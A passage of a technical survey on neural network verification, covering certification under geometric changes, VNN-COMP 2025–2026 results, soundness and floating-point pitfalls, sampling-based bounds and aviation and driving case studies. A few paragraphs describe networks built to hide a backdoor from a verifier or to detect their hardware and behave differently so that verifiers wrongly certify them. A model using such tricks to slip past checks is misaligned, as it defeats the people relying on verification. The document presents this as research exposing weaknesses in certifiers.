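We can see the effect by feeding the small network a point on a circle, x1 = cos θ and x2 = sin θ, for angles from −90° to 90°. The output is at least 1 at every angle, but the convex hull of this arc contains (0, 0), so a single linear bound in x1 and x2 cannot prove it. Now take the angles from 0° to 90°, or 0 to π/2 in radians. Both functions lie above the straight lines that join their end points:

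cos θ ≥ 1 − 2θ/π and sin θ ≥ 2θ/π.

The first neuron is always on and the second outputs at least 0, so

y ≥ cos θ + sin θ ≥ 1 − 2θ/π + 2θ/π = 1.

The terms in θ cancel, as the x2 terms did in the original bound. If the verifier had used just the range of each input, [0, 1], it would have proved only that y ≥ 0. The result for angles below 0° follows by symmetry.

Using the angle as the input also solves the Lipschitz problem. The slope of y with respect to θ is at most √2 per radian in absolute value, and the interval contains the line segment between any two angles. The output can therefore differ by at most √2 times the difference in angle. This bound is also easier to interpret than a limit per unit change in every pixel.

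DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and four co-authors published in 2019, applies this idea to rotation, scaling and similar changes. For each pixel, it finds one linear function of the transformation's parameters that lies below the pixel's value and one that lies above it. It first fits them to sampled parameter values. To make the result sound, it then bounds how far the true pixel value could cross each function between samples, and shifts the function by that amount.

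Semantify-NN (Mohapatra et al., 2020) represents a change to an image as extra layers at the front of the classifier. An ordinary verifier can then treat the combined network as a function of a few parameters, such as brightness, hue or rotation angle. Rotation remains difficult because a pixel's value can change rapidly with the angle, so the verifier may have to split the range of angles into many small intervals.

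Some changes to an image, such as adding fog to a clear street, have no simple formula. For these, researchers use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers. They let those numbers vary over a box or along a line, and verify the generator and the classifier together. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. A real photograph of fog that the generator cannot reproduce lies outside the certified region, even if the fog is no thicker than in the images inside it.

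## How the verifiers fare in competitions and audits

Most of the results in the last three sections come from the people who developed the methods. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared the tools under common rules every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost, so a team cannot leave out its bad results. The 2026 report has nine authors, six of whom also entered tools, but none of the six was on the winning team. Anyone can inspect the result files.

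### The rules

A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related queries, and whoever proposes it sets the time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours. Some queries therefore get 20 seconds and others 8 minutes. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. Fast answers have earned no bonus since 2025.

Nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance. A tool that answers "false" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers test by running the network on it. A "true" answer requires no supporting evidence and counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

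Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that this could make two contradictory answers both count as correct, because a property can hold on the exact input region and fail just outside it. Since 2026 a counterexample must lie exactly inside the region. If the network's output there misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that answered "true".

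Contradictions are therefore still possible. On a benchmark of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the organisers must have credited both a proof and a counterexample for at least one query. The output tolerance is probably the reason. Both answers may be right, since the proof concerns exact arithmetic and the counterexample comes from running a program.

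### What the tools solved

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Thirteen tools competed in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and these are the results of six of the tools:

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
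|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 (61%) | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 queries of a second track, which contains the benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted for.

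The 94% somewhat overstates the tools' ability. Almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants). α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of those and 91% of the rest. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack, then CROWN and then α-CROWN, without branch and bound. It solved nearly half of the queries, including 149 of 150 on a benchmark of malware classifiers, which means many queries no longer distinguish good verifiers from simple ones.

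Vibecheck came second, ahead of tools that had been in development for years. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and describe it as "vibe-coded". The organisers recorded no wrong answer from it in the main track. This suggests that developers can now write a competitive verifier quickly. It doesn't establish whether a regulator should trust Vibecheck's proofs, because the competition can expose a false proof only when somebody finds a counterexample.

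### Size, inputs and radius

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. These are α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | up to 37 million | up to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
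| Image generators | up to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary, and the tool left one query unsolved. The vision Transformers are about a thousand times smaller, with two or three layers, but the tool left more than a third of their queries unsolved. All 3,072 of their inputs vary, and they multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, which is harder to relax than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Transformer benchmarks, removed images that plain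 CROWN could verify, so the share of queries solved would be higher if all test images were included.

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some properties allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to every pixel. The benchmark's description doesn't give the radius, which limits how large those changes can be, so these proofs do not establish that a network of this size is robust to changes anyone would notice.

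No tool proved any of the 45 properties in the traffic sign benchmark. The networks restrict most of their weights to two values, which makes them small enough for a car's computer, and the best of them recognises 96% of German test signs. The queries allowed every pixel to change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably out of 255.

A verifier can also solve a high share of queries when each query covers only a very small region. On MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor object recognition, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries. In those queries, the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees.

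A benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen proposed in 2026 provides the clearest evidence on radius. He trained six image classifiers with a recent method that includes interval bounds in the training objective, then ran α,β-CROWN on each classifier for 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images, change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
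| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Certified accuracy, also called verified accuracy, is the share of images that a network is proved to classify correctly throughout the region. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, networks close to the best available for certification fall from two thirds to about one third on this measure as the radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255. Their ordinary accuracy falls too.

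The wide network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may not be less robust, because the verifier timed out on it more than twice as often. If robustness held in every query that timed out, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

Branch and bound uses up the available time because it needs new bounds for each subproblem. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing the bounds of every layer can take 10 seconds per subproblem, so a verifier that handled subproblems one at a time would finish ten within a 100-second limit. Their clipping method updates the bounds in 0.3 seconds.

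### Wrong answers, and answers that nobody could check

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer in 2026. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955. Its developer traced the errors at least partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58, most of them on safeNLP. NeuralSAT answered 963 safeNLP queries correctly, but it lost 12,900 points for its 86 wrong answers there, which reduced its score for the benchmark to zero.

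Only false proofs make a verifier unsound, but the published totals combine them with faulty counterexamples, so we cannot say how many of the 94 were false proofs.

Two benchmarks test for false proofs directly. The first, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas into networks using the construction from the earlier hardness argument. It contains 50 formulas known to have a solution and 50 known to have none, with up to 100 variables. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. CORA got 99 right and one wrong, and SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers.

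The second, SoundnessBench, contains properties with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. A tool with a soundness bug may "prove" such a property, and the planted input then exposes the error. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, solved 59 of the 60 queries, 45 of them by finding a counterexample. It answered the remaining query incorrectly, which was its only wrong answer in the main track. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. CORA found none of the planted inputs but claimed no false proofs. It proved 14 properties and left the rest open, as a sound but incomplete tool should.

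On other benchmarks a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The proposers of the vision Transformer benchmark removed the images for which an attack had succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 remaining queries. A tool could therefore answer "true" every time without losing a point. ACT, which came tenth overall, gave that answer to all 200 queries and took first place on the benchmark, although α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of the same properties. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. All 200 of ACT's answers may be correct, and ACT compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network to detect errors. But the competition provides no evidence for the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not prove, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

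The same weakness is more obvious in SobolBox, which samples the network, searches for the extreme outputs and reports "true" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The scoring gives a correct guess the same credit as a proof, and the organisers credited 204 of these answers as correct, including 115 on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

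### When the order of addition matters

A verifier with no bugs can still certify something false about the deployed program because of rounding. Computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number to a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart.

Consider a neuron input

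g(x) = x + 10⁸ − 10⁸ − 0.5, for x between 1 and 2.

In exact arithmetic, g lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so it is always positive. A 32-bit program that adds from left to right first computes x + 10⁸. It rounds this sum to 10⁸, the nearest number it can store, so x is lost. Subtracting 10⁸ leaves 0, and the final result is −0.5 for every x in the region. If the program adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the result is correct. The sign of the result therefore depends on the order of addition, even with the same weights and input. If that sign decides the class, the proof that g is positive does not hold for the first program.

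Ordinary networks rarely contain such weights, but someone could add them on purpose. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks whose real robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier reported, and used them to hide a backdoor from the verifier. A tiny random change to the weights defeated this attack, though they expected others to be possible.

In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that ordinary rounding errors are enough to produce a counterexample. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that, because a complete verifier is exact, one can use its answers to find an input whose certified region extends almost exactly to the decision boundary. A rounding error at the edge of that region can then change the label.

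In 2025 Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order in which it adds numbers and the precision of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested wrongly certified such a network. The attack requires a malicious supplier, so it provides little evidence about how often networks built in good faith fail. It shows that a certificate must cover the hardware and software that run the network as well as the network itself.

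### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

In 2025 Tobler and colleagues published a certifier with a machine-checked proof that the program is correct. It computes a Lipschitz constant L for the margin between two classes, valid for all inputs, and certifies a radius ε around an input if the margin at that input is greater than L·ε. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. But as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee assumes that the network also computes in exact arithmetic.

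L is usually larger than the true slope near any particular input, so the check has some slack, which might have absorbed the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this by searching for certified inputs with a counterexample inside their certified radius. The search starts from a test image, uses an attack to find a nearby image with another label, and repeatedly halves the distance between the two until it has a pair on either side of the decision boundary. It then moves one of the pair outwards while the check still passes.

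The search found counterexamples for all three networks on which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated their certifier. These networks classify handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. With 32-bit numbers, the counterexamples were at radii far too small to matter in practice. With the 16-bit formats, which save memory and time, the search found them at radii large enough to be meaningful. It still found some with 64-bit numbers, at much smaller radii.

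A short calculation explains the pattern. Let s be the true slope near the input and r the largest rounding error in the margin. Within a certified radius ε, the exact margin stays above (L − s)·ε, so rounding can change the label only if

r > (L − s)·ε.

The slack shrinks with the radius but the rounding error does not, so the certificates at risk are those for very small radii. If L is 10, s is 5 and r is one millionth, only certificates for radii below 0.0000002 can fail. The relative rounding error of float16 is 8,192 times that of the 32-bit format, which would raise this limit to about 0.0016. For bfloat16, which keeps even fewer digits, the factor is 65,536 and the limit would be about 0.013.

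### What each remedy covers

Verifiers usually compute in floating point, so a bound can be wrong even for a network evaluated in exact arithmetic. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up after every operation, so the true value stays between them. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this sense on ordinary processors. They don't make this claim for graphics processors, and they chose a machine with one for the 2026 competition.

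Outward rounding does not solve the problem with g. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers with outward rounding will compute bounds that contain the exact range, 0.5 to 1.5, and are barely wider, but the 32-bit program still returns −0.5, which is outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues proved that this gap affects interval arithmetic and its variants in general, and argued that bounding what the deployed program computes is much harder than bounding the exact range.

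Proof logs protect against bugs in the verifier by recording enough of its reasoning for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the small network of the earlier sections, the log would list the three subproblems and the slopes and multipliers for each, and a checker could redo the arithmetic with exact fractions. Checking a single certificate is fast, but a log needs an entry for every subproblem the search closes, and the whole-space search for the robot arm in the last section produced 56.5 million branches. VNN-COMP does not yet require such logs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. The logs would also settle cases like ACT's 200 answers.

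Formally verifying the certifier, as Tobler and colleagues did, removes the need for a log because it proves the program correct once for all inputs. This is practical because the certifier is simple: once L is known, certifying an input takes one run of the network and a few comparisons. The resulting bound is cruder, however. A constant that holds everywhere is useful only for networks trained to keep it small, as the networks in these tests were.

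Murray's own remedy accounts for rounding errors in the calculation. It uses the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, in which every operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where the size of δ is at most a known constant u, plus a tiny error for numbers close to zero. From this he derives a limit on how far each layer's result can be from the exact one, and a test that rules out numbers too large for the format. In outline, the margin must exceed L·ε plus an allowance for rounding.

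The same kind of calculation catches the fault in g. To a good approximation, the rounding error of a sum is at most u times the number of additions times the sum of the absolute values of the terms, whatever order the program adds them in. For g, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, there are three additions, and the absolute values add up to about 2 × 10⁸, so the allowance for rounding error is about 36. The exact result is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5, which is far less than this allowance, so the certifier would not certify g.

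Murray reports that certification remains practical with these allowances. A second version, for checking a network on its test set before release, reduces the allowances by measuring high-precision runs instead of relying only on worst-case limits. It was generally about as precise as ERAN, an established verifier, and many orders of magnitude faster. The theory covers fully connected ReLU networks but not functions such as tanh, whose rounding errors it does not model.

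AI tools wrote most of this work. Murray developed the theorems in conversation with ChatGPT, and Claude Code turned them into about 9,000 lines for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Murray audited the definitions and main theorem statements himself. This division of labour is reasonable because Rocq rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but cannot check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. The certifier is a separate Python program, also written with Claude Code. Rocq did not check it, although part of the program compares its results with those of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier.

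### Bounds tightened by sampling

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee in return for tighter bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, a method that changes only one step of linear relaxation. It runs the network on random points from the region and records the smallest and largest inputs to each hidden neuron, instead of proving a range for them. The lines around each ReLU then span a narrower range, which makes the final bound tighter.

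Interval arithmetic leaves plenty of room for tighter bounds. For a toy network with two hidden layers, Marzari and colleagues calculate that it gives an output range of −56 to 32, while the exact range is −33 to about 18.9. Sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones, but they can be too narrow. If an input takes a neuron outside its sampled range, the line meant to bound the ReLU from above may fall below it, and the final bound can be false.

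Sampling supports only a statement about probabilities, based on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Suppose we want to be 99% sure that at most 0.1% of the region exceeds the largest sampled value. The chance that n random points all miss the top 0.1% is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 4,603. The required number of samples does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, which is why sampling scales so well.

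Wilks's result does not limit how far the remaining 0.1% can exceed the sampled maximum. For example, a neuron that adds up 784 pixel changes, each between −1 and 1, has a true maximum of 784. Random changes mostly cancel, so the largest of 4,603 samples will be about 60. The result still holds, because far less than 0.1% of the region gives more than 60, but anyone can reach 784 by raising every pixel by 1.

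Marzari and colleagues recognise this weakness and add two theorems that limit the size of the error with high probability. The theorems use extreme value theory, as the CLEVER score does. This theory requires an assumption about how a distribution's tail thins out, and for the neuron above, 4,603 samples contain almost no information about what happens between 60 and 784.

With at least 99% confidence, Marzari and colleagues' method certified radii up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers did, and up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as two earlier probabilistic methods. It also gave answers for competition queries on which the leading verifiers had failed. They present it as a complement to formal verification, and argue that a worst-case method treats one isolated bad input the same as a large unsafe region. That is a good argument when the disturbances are random, as with sensor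 noise, and the sampling matches how they occur, but it fails when an attacker chooses the input or a fault pushes many sensors in the same direction at once.

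## Case studies in aircraft, road vehicles and trains

Unlike competition entrants, engineers who want to put a network on an aircraft have to choose the properties and input regions themselves, and then decide what to do about the queries that fail.

### Collision avoidance

ACAS X is intended to replace TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots when another aircraft comes too close. One version, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend. Another, ACAS Xu, is for drones and also uses turns. Both score every possible instruction in every situation and choose the one with the highest score. The designers calculate these scores in advance from a mathematical model of how encounters develop.

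The scores take up too much memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even when reduced by a factor of about 180, the horizontal ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the scores. The networks only approximate the table, and a wrong instruction could send an aircraft towards the intruder.

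In 2017, the Reluplex verifier checked ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks have since become a standard benchmark, and the verifier α,β-CROWN settled every query on it in the 2026 verification competition.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a similar check at Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. Engineers used Marabou, Reluplex's successor, to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They found that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as it should. Worryingly, they also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

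Cofer explains why unintended behaviour is hard to rule out in a neural network. In ordinary airborne software, engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement, which exposes code that does something nobody asked for, but they cannot trace a network's weights in this way. Tests that exercise every neuron are easy to pass and do not detect unintended behaviour. A verifier can search a whole region of inputs for such behaviour, but only after somebody has thought of the right property to check.

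Cofer also describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with a different safeguard. A conventional backup planner runs alongside the network, and a monitor predicts where each plan would take the aircraft and selects one. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. This arrangement needs no proof about the network, but the monitor and the backup planner must be trustworthy.

### Following an encounter to its end

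Whether aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of instructions, and a wrong instruction may do no harm if the next one corrects it. Julian and colleagues partly allowed for this by asking whether a later instruction could still keep the aircraft apart. They proposed using the thousands of counterexamples they found to refine the networks. They assumed that pilots respond immediately and left pilot delay to later work.

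Closed-loop studies cover the whole encounter. The verifier starts with a region of possible encounters, such as all intruders within some range of distances and headings. It bounds the network's outputs to find every instruction the network might give in that region. For each instruction, it computes a new region that contains every position the two aircraft could reach a moment later. It repeats these steps until the aircraft have passed each other. If none of the regions touches the collision zone, no encounter that begins in the first region can end in a collision, provided the aircraft move as the equations assume.

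Each enclosure may include positions that the aircraft cannot reach. The method carries these positions into the next step, so the error accumulates, and the method may fail to prove that a safe encounter is safe.

According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have proved closed-loop avoidance properties for HCAS, which gives turning instructions, and VCAS, which gives vertical ones. Both are simplified open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. A later comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance found no tool that was both complete and scalable, and each method made a different trade-off between coverage and running time.

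### Keeping a table for the mistakes

Another approach is to accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and to store the exceptions. Christensen and colleagues call the combination of network and stored exceptions a Safety Net. They describe an earlier version in which researchers divided the input space into boxes along the grid lines of the original table. For each box, the researchers used a verifier to check whether every instruction the network could give there agreed with the table. They ran DeepPoly first, then used the solvers Reluplex and Planet on the boxes it could not settle. They put any box still without a proof into a small backup table. In operation, the system checks the backup table first and runs the network only if the table has no entry for the current situation.

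An incomplete verifier works well here because a failed proof requires only a little extra memory. The two best designs agreed with the original table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Their networks occupied about 122 and 218 megabytes, but their backup tables took only 162 and 39 kilobytes. However, the 304,000 boxes covered only cases in which the time to closest approach is zero and both aircraft fly at fixed speeds.

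Christensen and colleagues extended the idea to every time step in HCAS and VCAS but replaced the verifier with an exhaustive test. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and VCAS has nine networks with about 4 million each, so testing every grid point takes 38.6 million runs in total. In the best designs, the networks gave the right instruction for at least 97% of the entries. The complete system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

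The exhaustive test covers only the grid points, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a box proof holds for every input between the grid lines. The HCAS grid has 41 bearings for the full circle, so neighbouring bearings are nine degrees apart on average. At a range of 10,000 feet, that is a gap of nearly 1,600 feet, while Julian and colleagues count an intruder as a near collision if it comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A real intruder will almost always be between grid points, so the guarantee applies to it only if the system first rounds its inputs to the grid.

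Both versions prove agreement with the table, so the combined system is only as safe as the table's advice. The full state spaces of the real systems are also up to 10,000 times larger than those of the simplified systems.

### Predicting wear, stress and braking distance

Some aviation networks estimate quantities that engineers could otherwise obtain only by slow simulation or inspection. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) summarises a study it published with Collins in April 2023. The two organisations investigated whether formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software, could support the approval of neural networks. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the network does not control anything in flight.

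*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) covers stability, robustness and monotonicity. EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, a distinction that most of the research literature does not make. The paper defines monotonicity for a condition indicator, a measure of the bearing's state, as a sequence of values over a time window. Many inputs therefore change together, whereas the monotonicity property certified earlier for the census network varied one feature and kept the others fixed. A bound on a single partial derivative would not be enough to verify monotonicity in this case.

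The requirements should hold for all inputs, but checking them globally took too much computation, so Kirov and colleagues replaced each one with local properties around points in the test data. They expressed these as linear constraints and combined bound propagation with a search for counterexamples by simulation. They report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. They left it to future work to measure experimentally, and to bound mathematically, how well the local properties represent the global requirement. Until that is done, the proofs give no assurance about a bearing whose readings fall outside every tested neighbourhood.

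EASA's summary lists using formal methods for several certification objectives as an achievement, and the tools' scalability as a challenge. Collins also contributed the network to the verification competition as a benchmark.

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding case at Airbus. Maintenance programmes often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had similar flight histories, and plan for the worst case. Tailoring maintenance to each aircraft would save money, but it requires calculating the stress its parts have sustained, and conventional simulations are too slow for this. Airbus therefore trained networks to predict 81 stresses from 216 loads. The networks are small, with two hidden layers and 165 neurons, but all 216 inputs can vary at once.

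The stability property limits how much predicted stresses may change when every load can change by up to 5% of its value. On the network's normalised scale, a predicted stress with a magnitude of at most 10 may change by no more than 1, and a larger stress by no more than 5%. Airbus's experts on aircraft structures helped set these limits. Oddly, the limit halves just above 10, so a stress of 9.9 may change by 1 but a stress of 10.1 by only about 0.5.

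Airbus used to check stability by sampling random points around each test input, which was slow and left most of the neighbourhood unexamined. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced this with a three-step method. They first run an attack that searches the neighbourhood for a point where any of the 81 outputs falls outside its limits. If the attack fails, they use CROWN to try to prove that no such point exists. They then use an exact solver to settle the remaining cases.

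*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) gives results for 1,000 test points. About 45% of them were unstable, and the attack found all of these, so the formal methods revealed no new failures. They did confirm that the remaining points were stable, which the attack alone could not show. Running CROWN before the exact solver left few points for the slowest step and considerably reduced the total time.

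The requirement may account for some of the failures. If a stress equals one load minus another, and the loads are 100 and 60, the stress is 40 and the rule allows it to change by 2. Raising the first load by 5% and lowering the second by 5% changes the stress by 8, so even a network that reproduced this formula perfectly would fail the test. Loads on a real structure can partly cancel in the same way, so it would be worth running the test on the original simulation before attributing the failures to the network.

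Airbus treated the result as a reason to improve the networks. Most outputs were naturally stable, but about 40% caused the problems. Ducoffe's team added attacked inputs to the training data. For five of the problematic outputs, they also trained separate networks with proven bounds in the training objective, which lowered the attacks' success rate by a further 5–10%. The tested networks were research prototypes, less mature than the ones Airbus was then developing for use.

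Airbus has also taken an interest in networks that estimate braking distance. Caterina Urban used them as the running example in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial she gave at the company. Her method is abstract interpretation, the family of sound enclosures that includes DeepPoly. A safety property concerns one run of a program, for example that the predicted distance is never negative. A hypersafety property compares several runs, for example that a heavier aircraft never gets a shorter predicted distance, all else being equal. According to its abstract, the talk compares several enclosures on such properties, but the abstract gives no verification results.

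### What MLEAP found

EASA intended ForMuLA's results to feed into MLEAP, a larger two-year project, begun in May 2022, on methods for approving machine learning. Airbus Protect, the French laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP for EASA, and the views in their report are their own, not the agency's. They studied three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu.

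The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP* final report (2024) rates formal methods as suitable for checking the stability of a trained network. It also rates them as the only suitable choice for reachability, which includes the closed-loop question of whether an aircraft can ever enter a dangerous state. Statistical tests cannot give the strong guarantee this question needs. Where chance affects the outcome, a verifier can combine its enclosures with a probability model to put an upper bound on the likelihood of reaching such a state.

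The consortium's reservations are about scale. Current tools can verify mostly local robustness and stability properties, with exceptions where the network has few enough inputs. Most tools were still academic, although a few industrial ones had begun to appear. The consortium recommends combining formal, statistical and empirical methods to cover as much of the input space as possible. It rated each type of method by prior judgement, which is weaker evidence than a count of solved queries, but its ratings agree with the experience at Collins and Airbus.

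### Landing and taxiing by camera

A camera gives a network far more inputs than a collision-avoidance system or a set of load sensors does. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) describes a way to avoid most of these inputs when verifying an aircraft landing controller. The controller has two layers of 128 neurons and was trained on recorded trajectories. A second network, placed in front of the controller, replaces the camera and calculates what the runway looks like from a given position and angle. The verifier can then treat the aircraft's position and angle as the inputs, like the rotation angle of the image in an earlier section.

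The images were only 16 × 16 pixels, and the developers report verification times for up to 500 small regions of the state space. A one-megapixel camera would have about 4,000 times as many pixels. The harder problem, as with generated images of fog, is that real images with rain on the lens or a shadow across the runway would fall outside the verified set.

Boeing's experimental taxiing system had a neural network that tracked the centreline of a runway from camera images. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wrote a program that describes runway scenarios and used it to generate tests in a flight simulator. When the aircraft failed, they looked for the cause, ran further tests to confirm it, and retrained the network. This removed several kinds of failure and improved the system as a whole. The tests did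 not cover every possible input, so they could not rule out other failures, but they ran the complete system on realistic images, which the landing proof did not.

More recent work sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), also approaches the problem through the whole system. It considers a hypothetical system that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and an autopilot steers. "DAL A" is the highest design assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and Paul and colleagues chose it to make their study demanding. They develop structured safety arguments for the system and maintain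 that analysing a network in isolation is not enough for an application of this kind.

### Cars and trains

Some cars drive themselves part of the time and hand control back to the driver when necessary, so it helps to predict how quickly the driver will react. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu draw on their study of shared-control driving to offer guidance on checking such a predictor with Marabou. Their example classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast.

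A local robustness check finds the smallest change to the inputs that changes the prediction. A targeted check tests only whether one particular error can occur, such as labelling a fast driver as slow. A network can pass this check more easily, and the engineer can concentrate on the worst error. But when a car is about to hand over control, the opposite error looks more dangerous, because a slow driver labelled as fast would get too little time to take over.

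A sensitivity check varies one input at a time and finds how far that input can move before the prediction changes. Engineers can measure this distance separately in each direction, which may reveal a bias. If a small rise in one input changes the prediction but a large fall does not, they know to worry more about sensor errors that raise the reading.

Grese and Pasareanu also suggest a way to cover more of the input space than the neighbourhoods of individual test points. An algorithm groups the data into clusters of points that share a label, and the verifier finds the largest ball around each cluster's centre in which the prediction stays constant. While driving, the car could then check whether its current input lies inside one of these balls, and treat the prediction with more caution if it does not. The car would need an accurate copy of the verified regions on board and a safe response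 to inputs outside them.

Camera-based driving functions are much harder to verify. No tool proved any of the properties in the competition's traffic sign benchmark, whereas α,β-CROWN proved most of those about adaptive cruise control.

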